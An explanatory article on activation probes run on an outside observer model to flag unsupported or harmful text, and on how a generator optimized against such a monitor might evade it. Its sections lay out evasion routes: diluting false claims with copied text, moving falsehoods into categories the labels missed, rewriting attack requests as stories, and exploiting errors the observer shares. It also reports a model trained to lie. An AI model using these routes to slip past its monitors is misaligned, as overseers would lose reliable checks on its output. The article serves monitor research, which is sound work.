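# Generators optimized against an outside observer's activation monitor

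## The generator, the observer model and the probe

Language models sometimes write fluent text that is false or harmful. One way to catch it is to have a second language model, the observer, process text that the first model, the generator, has finished writing. A small classifier, the probe, turns the numbers that the observer computes as it does so into a score, and a high score flags the text. Such probes can be quite accurate on text that wasn't written to evade them. It is less clear what happens when somebody instructs or trains the generator to keep the score low. The generator might stop writing false text, or it might keep writing it in a form that the probe misses.

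In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) took news articles with existing summaries and had an OpenAI model rewrite one sentence of each summary. One version of the new sentence had to contain a made-up detail, be grammatical and have at most 40 words, while the other had to stick to what the article reported. A separate model, such as one from Google's Gemma 2 series, then read the article and summary as a single document, and a probe on that model scored the result.

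Suppose the article reports that a town council has closed a bridge for repairs, and the summary adds that the repairs will cost $4 million. The article gives no figure. The rest of the summary is fine, and the sentence about the cost sounds like something a newspaper would print. A working monitor flags it anyway. (Strictly, the probe in this experiment detects text that the article doesn't support, which is a slightly different thing from falsehood. The repairs might really cost $4 million.)

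### From activations to a flag

The observer splits the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers, and these vectors are the observer's activations. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used observers with 28 to 48 layers and up to 5,120 numbers per vector. Each token's vector includes information from the tokens before it, so the vector at "$4 million" can reflect that no price appeared in the article.

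A probe usually needs one vector per text, which researchers have obtained in different ways. O'Neill and colleagues took the vector at the final full stop, by which point the observer has processed the rest of the text. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the vectors over all the response tokens, at a layer near the middle of the observer. They excluded the vectors for the source passage because those are the same whether or not the response is faithful.

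The probe itself is very simple. In both papers it is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds everything up:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%. To fit w and b, the researchers need labeled summaries, some with an invented detail and some without. The observer's own weights stay frozen throughout.

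The threshold is how high a score must be for a text to be flagged, and O'Neill and colleagues typically set it at s = 0. The monitor consists of the observer, the probe, the threshold and a rule for what follows a flag, such as blocking the text or sending it to a person.

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. If 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an invented fact and the monitor flags 90 of those 100, its true positive rate (TPR) is 90%. If it also flags 18 of the 900 good summaries, its false positive rate (FPR) is 2%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. False alarms take up somebody's time, so developers often choose an FPR they can tolerate and accept the resulting TPR. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, did this with FPRs that typically ranged from 0.01% to 10%.

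When bad text is rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even at the same detection and false-alarm rates. If only 10 of the 1,000 summaries contain an invented fact, the monitor above catches 9 of them and raises about 20 false alarms. This is one reason a threshold that suits a test set may not suit a deployed system. Rathmayr and colleagues advise setting a new threshold when the share of unsupported text differs from that in their benchmark.

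The third common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad text scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. If two bad summaries score 3.1 and 0.4, and two good ones score 1.0 and −2.0, the bad summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

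AUROC can miss evasion. If every text's score drops by five points, the AUROC doesn't change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold may stop flagging anything. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, therefore reports a probe's accuracy at its original threshold as well as its AUROC.

### What the generator can change

Many earlier probes were self-probes, which read the activations of the generator itself instead of a separate observer model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a self-probe that scores every token as the generator produces it, to detect invented names, dates and citations. In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, and a token-by-token score can flag exactly those digits. A self-probe also needs little extra compute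 because the generator has already computed the activations, whereas an observer requires an extra pass through a second model.

An observer is independent of the generator because it needs only the text. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that a self-probe stops being valid when the generator changes, and that nobody outside the company can attach one to a model behind a closed interface. The observer also doesn't have to be larger than the generator. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared self-detection with outside observers, including one smaller than the generator.

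For evasion, the most important difference between a self-probe and a probe on an outside observer is whether training the generator can change the probed activations. A generator in training (called the policy) can lower a self-probe's score by writing something else, or by writing the same sentence about the $4 million while its activations move to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The second method doesn't work against an outside observer with frozen weights, because the same document always gets the same score, however the generator has changed.

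A little calculus makes this exact. Write π(y) for the probability that the generator writes summary y, and s(y) for the probe's score. The average score is the sum of π(y) s(y) over all possible summaries. When training changes the generator's weights, the average changes by

Σ s(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇s(y)

where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the generator's weights. The left-hand sum covers changes in what the generator writes. The right-hand sum covers changes in the score of a text that itself stays the same. With an outside observer, s(y) doesn't depend on the generator's weights, so the right-hand sum is zero.

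*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) contains an almost pure example of the right-hand sum. In one of its methods, the model learns from a fixed set of online comments, and the training loss includes a penalty equal to the probe's estimate that the model's activations are toxic. Because the comments are fixed, the penalty can fall only if the activations change.

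For the generator to affect the score only through its text, both the probe and the model that supplies the activations must stay fixed. *Honesty Is a Race* freezes only the probe, which it fits on a model before training and applies unchanged to the same model's activations at later stages. The activations still come from the model being trained, so this is a self-probe.

Several experiments meet that condition with a frozen copy of the generator. In Parekh and Goyal (2026), *Drop the Act*, the policy and the scoring model start from the same weights. The policy writes, the frozen copy reads that exact text, and training changes only the policy. Their probe is meant to detect padding in a model's reasoning rather than falsehood. To reduce invented claims, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also run their reward probes on the frozen starting model, and they note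 that a different model could supply the activations. Cundy and Gleave also apply their lie detector to the original model's activations.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters, using rewards from a probe on a separate Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. The probe judges whether an answer meets a list of grading criteria. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that trains a generator directly against a falsehood probe on an observer from an unrelated model family. Applying the existing results to that case requires extrapolation, more for some experiments than for others.

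### Degrees of pressure

A generator can come under more or less pressure to get past a monitor.

At the low end, nothing in the generator's prompt or training refers to the monitor. These cases include the news summaries, where the prompt asked for a made-up detail but didn't mention a probe, and ordinary mistakes by a model trying to summarize correctly.

In a stronger setup, the prompt tells the generator to avoid being flagged by the monitor. For example, it might ask for wording that won't raise a flag when another model checks the summary. The generator has to guess what will work, because it gets no feedback on whether a given wording succeeded.

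The generator's guesses can improve with feedback. Suppose the probe flags the $4 million sentence. The generator tries "repairs will run into the millions", which is also flagged, and then "the repairs will be costly", which passes. Prasad and colleagues use a similar channel for a good purpose: when their probe fires on a claim, the generator must choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Someone who wanted to keep the false claim could use the same channel to search for a wording that passes. They could also skip the feedback, generate a hundred drafts and keep the one with the lowest score. Neither method changes the generator's weights, so nothing carries over to the next conversation.

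Training on the score makes the change permanent. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several versions of each text, each version gets a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-reward versions more likely. The monitor's score can affect the reward in several ways. Parekh and Goyal give zero reward to any text whose score reaches a threshold, so the generator gets a pass or a fail. Xie and colleagues feed the probe's probabilities into the reward without a cutoff, which also rewards small improvements. In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, the detector affects only the labels on a set of example answers. A separate reward model learns from those labels, and in their reinforcement learning runs the generator trains on that model's scores rather than the detector's.

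Developers usually add a brake, the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Cundy and Gleave write the quantity that training maximizes as

J = R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π is the generator in training, π₀ is a reference model that stays fixed, and β sets the strength of the brake. The KL term is the average, over texts the generator writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under π than under π₀. If the generator has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write some sentence, that sentence contributes about 2.3 to the average. At β = 0.1, their default, this costs 0.23 points of reward. A strange phrase that happens to please the probe therefore has to earn enough reward to pay for its strangeness.

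This setup doesn't determine how the generator gets a low score. It can leave out the cost of the repairs, which is what the developer wants, or it can state the invented cost in a way the probe misses. Both earn the same reward from the monitor, so distinguishing them requires a separate check of whether the summary is faithful to the article.

### Three senses of "undetectable"

Calling a model's lies "undetectable" can mean at least three things, some of them much stronger claims than others. Later sections group the findings by which of the three claims they support.

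The weakest claim is that the text scores below the current threshold. This claim covers only one setting of one monitor. Suppose the threshold is 0, honest summaries score around −6, and the trained generator's false summaries score around −1. The monitor flags none of the false summaries. A threshold of −3 would catch most of them but would also raise some extra false alarms.

A stronger claim is that the text gets past even a probe retrained on the generator's new output. Wehner and Fritz distinguish probes used in training, held-out probes that never influenced training, and new probes fitted from scratch afterwards. If the held-out probes still work, the generator has probably adapted to the quirks of one probe. If only the new ones work, the difference between good and bad text is still in the activations but has moved. Their probes read the generator's own activations. An outside observer's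 activations for a given text can't move, so retraining tests whether they still separate the new false texts from the new true ones. Retraining also needs new labels, so someone has to find out, without the probe's help, which of the new texts are false.

The strongest claim is that every feasible detector would miss the text. A feasible detector can use any observer, any kind of probe and any evidence that a checker could realistically get, including a phone call to the council about the bridge. Failed probes can't establish this claim, because the next one might use a larger observer or a document the others lacked. Establishing it requires an argument about what information the text and the available evidence contain.

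## How a probe on an observer model detects unsupported text

Rathmayr and colleagues found that, on a data-center GPU, an observer with 3 billion parameters took an average of 60 milliseconds to check a response, and one with 14 billion took 198 milliseconds.

### The steps

The first step is to combine the source and the response into one document. Rathmayr and colleagues put the source passages at the top, then the question, the label "Response:" and the response. O'Neill and colleagues put the article before the summary. If the summary came first, its activations would be the same whatever the article reported, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens.

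The observer then runs one forward pass, in which the document goes through all its layers once. The numerical precision has to match the one used to fit the probe. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally mixed two precisions, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

Both teams chose which layer to probe by fitting probes on several layers and testing them on training examples held out from the fitting. O'Neill and colleagues found that detection improved through the early layers, peaked in the middle or later ones and then leveled off. In Rathmayr and colleagues' observers, the best layer was at or just past the middle, and using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

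A probe's performance also depends on how the token vectors are combined into a single vector. In a trial on 5,000 training responses, Rathmayr and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 by averaging over the response and 0.63 to 0.70 by taking the second-to-last token. A probe that reads a single late token can also miss a false claim made early in the response. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, fitted last-token probes on short conversations that ended with a falsehood. The probes worked on other short conversations but did very poorly when harmless talk followed the falsehood. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to look for lies recovered much of the lost performance, and even a phrase about counting letters helped a little. Without such a phrase, a generator might get a false claim past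 a last-token probe by changing the subject afterwards.

The last steps are normalization and logistic regression. Some of the numbers in an activation vector vary much more than others, so Rathmayr and colleagues subtract each number's training average and divide by its standard deviation. They also compress the vector to the 512 combinations of numbers that vary most across the training texts. Without compression, the probe on their largest observer had thousands of weights to fit and more or less memorized the training examples, with an AUROC of 0.9995 on those responses and only 0.801 on new ones. Compression raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894. Penalizing large weights more heavily worked about as well.

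### A worked example

Suppose the observer has only three numbers per token, and the response is the invented claim about the bridge, split into four tokens:

| Token | Activations |
|---|---|
| Repairs | (2, 0, 5) |
| cost | (4, 1, 5) |
| $4 | (6, 3, 3) |
| million | (8, 4, 3) |

The average is h = (5, 2, 4). Let the training averages be (3, 1, 4) and the standard deviations (2, 0.5, 4). Normalizing gives

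z = ((5 − 3)/2, (2 − 1)/0.5, (4 − 4)/4) = (1, 2, 0)

With weights w = (0.5, 1, −0.8) and constant b = −1, the score is

s = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 − 0.8 × 0 − 1 = 1.5

and the probability is σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. The monitor flags the claim. A faithful sentence with average activations (4, 0.5, 6) normalizes to (0.5, −1, 0.5), scores −2.15 and gets a probability of about 10%.

The normalization can be folded into the weights, which gives the same score straight from the raw activations:

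s = 0.25 h₁ + 2 h₂ − 0.2 h₃ − 2.95

This is the formula the published probes use, σ(w · h + b). Because the score is linear, the score of an averaged text is the average of its tokens' scores, so accurate tokens can dilute an unsupported claim. Suppose twelve tokens of accurate text, with an average score of −2.15, follow the four tokens about the cost. The whole response then scores (4 × 1.5 + 12 × (−2.15))/16, or about −1.24, which is a probability of 22%, and the claim passes. The dilution is probably milder in a real observer, because later tokens also carry some information about the earlier claim and the training responses include long ones with a single error.

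### Invented details and logical contradictions

O'Neill and colleagues tested their probe on three datasets. Two contain news summaries, with 1,000 examples each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The third, ContraTales, has 2,000 examples built from short stories written by language models. The first sentence of each story states a fact, and the last sentence either is consistent with it or contradicts it. For example, one story begins by saying that a man has been bald for ten years, and in the contradictory version he goes to the barber for a haircut.

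They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision, P) with the true positive rate (R):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The probe's F1 was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, but 0.75 on ContraTales. If half the stories contain a contradiction, a monitor that flags every story gets 0.67, so 0.75 is not very good. The largest observer, with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.84 on ContraTales. The 9-billion-parameter observer improved from 0.75 to 0.89 after further training on 1,000 correct story endings.

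The news task may simply be easy. A made-up detail usually adds new words, such as "$4 million" in a summary of an article that gives no figure. A detector that only measured how many of the summary's word sequences were missing from the article came within about 15 points of the probe on news. The haircut sentence contains nothing so conspicuous, so the observer has to connect the barber with a fact from several sentences earlier to catch it.

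A probe fitted on one news collection worked almost as well on the other, while the word-sequence detector fell from 0.78 to 0.42. But the same OpenAI model wrote the altered sentences in both collections from the same prompts, so this is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. Any pattern the model produces when asked to make something up would appear in both. Also, only the prompt for faithful sentences asked for concision. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text may contain such patterns, which may have inflated their scores.

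They also tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. While Gemma 2 2B summarized articles, they added a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to the model's activations at one layer. A strong push toward "unsupported" produced unsupported statements in 86% of summaries. A strong push the other way lowered the rate to 35%, but 84% of the summaries then repeated themselves. Repetition leaves less room for unsupported statements, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop reflects greater faithfulness.

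Other steering results are mixed. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, made a model more truthful on a multiple-choice test by removing a similar direction from its activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions corrected none of seven models' errors. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations behind a truth probe into thousands of simpler features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. A monitor can work without causal influence on the observer, since its score only has to correlate with the label. But a successful steering test would have been good evidence that the probe tracks unsupported text itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

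### Ordinary errors from six generators

Rathmayr and colleagues used more realistic errors. Their data come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that six language models wrote from source material without being asked to invent anything. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages, and a response counts as unsupported if it contains at least one such passage.

The probes were fitted on 15,090 of these responses and tested on 2,700 others, about 35% of them unsupported. Across four observers, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. The 3-billion-parameter observer did nearly as well as the 14-billion one. Summaries were the hardest material, at 0.77 to 0.84. The results for the largest observer vary with the generator:

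| Generator | Unsupported responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Average of the six | | 0.857 |
| All responses pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 |

The pooled figure is higher than the average because it also compares responses from different generators. Mistral's responses are unsupported six times as often as GPT-4's, so a probe that only scored Mistral's style higher would rank many pairs correctly. The average, 0.857, is fairer for a monitor that checks a single generator. The differences between individual generators are less certain, since only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test responses were unsupported.

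To test the probe on an unfamiliar generator, Rathmayr and colleagues refitted it with one of the six left out. In the strictest version, which also kept every test passage out of the training data, the AUROC changed by between −0.018 and +0.013 depending on the generator. They estimate that an unseen generator lowers the AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, however, so the results don't show how well the probe would detect current models' errors.

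Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the observers directly whether any part of the response was unsupported. The observers' answers gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model, so the activations seem to contain information that the answers don't reveal. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers tried only one prompt and the observers had to answer without reasoning first. The AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, suggests that the prompt suited at least one observer badly. A strong current model that could work through the source claim by claim might do much better.

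Two other studies support the idea that a model can detect errors it didn't make. Gupta and Buscaldi tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. An outside observer's activations worked as well as the generator's own or better, even when the observer was smaller. The task is still hard, and the best F1 for these starting tokens was 0.35 with one generator's own activations. Obeso and colleagues found that probes fitted on one model could detect invented names, dates and citations in the output of others. Their monitor has no source text to compare against, so it depends on what the model learned in training. A language model with web search produced the labels. It found about 81% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly marked about 16% of the unchanged items as errors.

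An outside observer is less suited to detecting lies that depend on the generator's own state. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) distinguishes contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective ones, which can't be identified without knowing more about the model. If two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words and only one has such a goal, only that model is lying, but the observer gives both denials the same score.

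### What the score might depend on

Neither O'Neill et al. nor Rathmayr et al. tested a generator that adapts to the monitor. Their accuracy figures therefore can't show whether the probe responds to missing support or to something correlated with it in the training data.

Suppose the toy probe's third number grows with how much wording a summary copies from the article. Faithful summaries copy more, so training gave this number a negative weight. The generator keeps the false claim about the $4 million and adds sentences copied from the article, which raises the third number from 4 to 14 and leaves the other two unchanged. The score drops from 1.5 to −0.5, so the false claim passes.

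The real probe may also respond to repetition. O'Neill and colleagues ran it over a million stretches of ordinary text. They found no pattern in the highest-scoring stretches, but the lowest-scoring ones consistently contained repeated sentences or formulaic language. Their scores went down to about −30, while the threshold is typically 0. This association is natural, because copying the source usually makes a summary faithful. But a generator could copy a great deal and still add one false sentence, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't test whether the probe would miss it.

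Length is even easier to change. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. In Rathmayr and colleagues' test data, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. But among responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881. Lee and colleagues got a similar result on three other datasets, where removing the effect of length changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. A generator that wrote shorter falsehoods would probably gain little, at least within the range of lengths in these datasets.

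The labels are another source of error, because a probe trained on them also learns the annotators' mistakes. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared the original RAGTruth labels with a refined set. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents found by a search.) The two sets disagreed on 1,546 responses, and the original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of those. Of the newly marked passages, 39% were generalizations that went beyond the source, 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies, and 18% presented an inference as a fact.

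The training data for a probe fitted on the original labels thus includes many such passages marked as acceptable. A generator optimized against the probe could move its falsehoods into these categories, for example by writing that the council "often closes bridges" when the article mentions one closure. Such errors would also be hard to notice in testing, because a test set labeled the same way would count the missed claim as a correct pass.

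A probe's performance on other datasets gives some idea of how much it depends on its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes, without refitting, to HaluEval, a separate collection of supported and unsupported text. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does have summaries, so a missing text type would not explain the lower scores there.

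Lee and colleagues gave models prewritten true and false texts, much as an observer would receive them, and computed the difference between the average activations of the two groups. This difference carried most of the signal that distinguished true texts from false ones. But the directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a pilot with 817 examples, the direction from prewritten texts gave an AUROC of 0.477 on text that the model had generated itself, which is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues think that different types of hallucination have different directions, but each direction may instead partly reflect how its dataset was built. Either way, a generator might evade a probe by switching to a kind of falsehood that the probe's training data lacked.

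### Truth or the prescribed answer

Sometimes the training data can't determine which of two things a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies, where the true bit is always the answer that the game prescribes. A probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training labels, so it would be the same probe. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so if the probe has an AUROC of a for the truth, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

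Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The probe fitted on conversations with allies then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe, fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the 0.006 alone is not evidence that the model had hidden the truth.

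Testing on more ally conversations wouldn't have exposed the problem. In another experiment, two probes on Llama 3.1 8B were both perfectly accurate with allies, but their AUROCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

The experiment is limited as evidence about observers because the probes used the playing model's own activations, taken just before a one-token answer. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have found little more than a copy of the prompt. That probe had about twice as many training examples as the probes fitted on allies, and not all of those failed. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes fitted on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

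However, the argument about labels applies to any probe, including one on an outside observer. In O'Neill and colleagues' news data, a sentence is unsupported exactly when the prompt asked for invention. If the probe partly measures the style of requested invention, a generator could lower the probe's score by writing falsehoods in the style of a careful summary. RAGTruth avoids this particular confusion because its generators made errors without being told to.

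### Probes for harmful content

Detecting harmful text requires a different probe, because harmful text can be entirely accurate. Instructions for breaking into a computer, for example, are more dangerous when they're correct, but a probe for unsupported claims isn't designed to flag correct instructions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. These are self-probes on the Gemini model serving the user, and they check the user's prompt, not the model's reply. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on outputs to future work.

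The difficulty lies in separating attacks from similar but legitimate requests. A request for instructions on attacking a database should be flagged, while a question about how attackers got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 should not. The table compares the probe that they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same inputs:

| Input | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
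|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests with known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

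The dilution from the toy example is severe in very long prompts. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attack requests inside them, and Kramár and colleagues had to combine the tokens differently to fix this.

Of the tests in these studies, the stories in the last row come closest to deliberate evasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack request as a story, with one attempt per request and no access to the probe's score. Another model checked that the response to each story was still harmful. The probe missed more than two in five of the stories.

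## What would make a falsehood or harmful text undetectable

A better probe might have detected the stories that the probe on Gemini missed. Research on detecting AI-written text offers a way to tell when even the best possible probe would fail.

### The total variation bound

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) worked out how well the best possible detector could distinguish a machine's writing from a person's. The answer depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much the two sources of text differ. TV is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing it.

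Suppose only three sentences are possible. A person writes them with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and a machine with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.2. TV ranges from 0, when the person and the machine are equally likely to write any given text, to 1, when no text can come from both.

TV is also the largest gap that any set of texts can show between the two sources. A detector with a threshold picks out one such set, the texts it flags, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV:

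TPR ≤ FPR + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The inequality cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area can be at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Multiplied out, this is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would perform poorly. When TV is 0.6, the limit rises to 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.92, but at an FPR of 1% even this detector would catch at most 61% of the machine's texts.

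### True and false texts rarely overlap

The proof works for any two sources of text. Replacing human and machine writing with true and false texts gives a very different result.

A person and a machine can write exactly the same sentence. Sadasivan and colleagues expect this overlap to grow as models get better at imitating people, which would make machine-written text harder to detect. True and false texts don't overlap in this way when they make precise claims about fixed facts. If the bridge repairs cost $2 million, the sentence "the repairs cost $4 million" is false whoever writes it and however skillful the generator is. TV between the true and false texts is therefore 1, and the bound becomes AUROC ≤ 1, which places no limit on a detector. An ideal reader who knew all the facts could separate the two groups perfectly.

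An ideal reader needs less knowledge when the monitor only has to detect claims that a source article doesn't support, because the reader can check them against the article. Claims without a source are harder because the reader has to know the answer already or work it out, so a monitor that succeeds at the first task may still fail at the second. Jayabahu warns that a probe that reads a fact stated in the prompt doesn't solve the problem of truths that a monitor has to infer.

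### What a probe can use

Real observers aren't ideal readers, but in principle surprisingly little information is lost between the text and the probe. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts almost surely produce different last-token activations in standard language models. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. The result has exceptions, such as models whose numbers have been rounded coarsely to save memory, and the theorem doesn't directly cover the averaged vectors that Rathmayr and colleagues used.

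If the activations identify the text, the total variation distance (TV) between the activations of true and false texts is still 1, but a simple probe may be unable to use the difference. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans that a reader can't use without decrypting them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) therefore describes usable information as relative to the observer.

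As an observer's layers process a text, their computation makes more of the information usable. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters some premises and a conclusion, and fitted probes for whether the conclusion followed. The probes' AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. The input contained the answer from the start, but a linear probe could read it only after the middle layers had processed it.

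The bound becomes useful again if it covers only the probes that are actually available. Let G be the largest gap between TPR and FPR that any logistic regression on a particular observer's activations can achieve. The same proof then gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + G − G²/2

for every such probe. Sadasivan and colleagues take a similar step when they define a "computational" version of TV for detectors that have to run in a reasonable time.

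Unlike TV, G can be small even when no text is both true and false. If a generator learned to write falsehoods for which G was 0.2, retraining the probe could never raise its AUROC above 0.68. The falsehoods would then be nearly undetectable in the second of the three senses, for this observer and this type of probe. A larger observer might still easily distinguish them from true text.

The formula also gives a lower bound on G from a measured AUROC. The probe on Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer had an AUROC of 0.811 on GPT-4's responses, so G for those responses must be at least about 0.39. Ordinary errors are therefore far from undetectable, but a generator optimized against the monitor may produce different ones.

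### Limits of computation

Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the observer has all the information but may be unable to process it. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model reads the moves and a proposed final position, which may be wrong. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of some other path, so the position alone can't show whether it is wrong. A probe given only the position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

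With the moves included, the probe's AUROC was 0.70 for paths of two or three steps and 0.58 for paths of four to six. Anyone could check the longer paths on squared paper, but the model apparently couldn't keep track of the ant in a single pass. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with less than 0.60 for the smaller model.

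Reasoning at length before answering also helps. On the logic task, it raised the small model's accuracy from 50%, when the model answered "yes" to everything, to 90%. Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" was enough to raise accuracy to 81%, so not all of the gain came from better logic.

The logic task also shows that a probe can score well without checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817. Without premises, the probe scored 0.933 on negated conclusions, which often sound odd on their own. It scored only 0.592 on false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, compared with 0.915 when the premises were included.

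A generator could remove the easy part of this signal by making its falsehoods as plausible as the truth. For example, it could invent a cost of $4 million for repairing a bridge, since many bridge repairs cost that much. The probe would then depend on how well the observer compares the claim with the article.

### Limits of knowledge

An observer may also lack the relevant fact or associate the wrong things. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted the errors into two groups. Some errors follow a strong association, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Others have little connection to the subject, as when a model names a city for somebody it has learned nothing about. To tell the groups apart, the researchers blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured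 how much its prediction changed.

| Errors | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Without a strong association | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Following a strong association | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The table gives the AUROC of probes on the last token. The second kind of error was also more common for famous subjects, at 14% of answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular. The sorting method partly builds in the result, because an error counted as associated only if the name mattered more than it did for the average correct answer.

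These were self-probes, and an outside observer might have correctly encoded Honolulu as Obama's birthplace. But models are trained on much of the same text, so they probably share many false associations. Rewarding a generator for low monitor scores could therefore favor errors that the observer shares.

A confident, well-argued falsehood might change what the observer represents as true. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment on conversations between two language models, in which one model's assertion could shift the other's internal representation of whether a statement was true. The experiment didn't test monitors.

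### Claims that the text can't settle

So far the claims have been precise and the facts fixed. If claims are vague or the facts can change, true and false texts can overlap, and the original bound applies again. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category to true and false, for statements that a model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. A lot of ordinary writing would belong in this third category.

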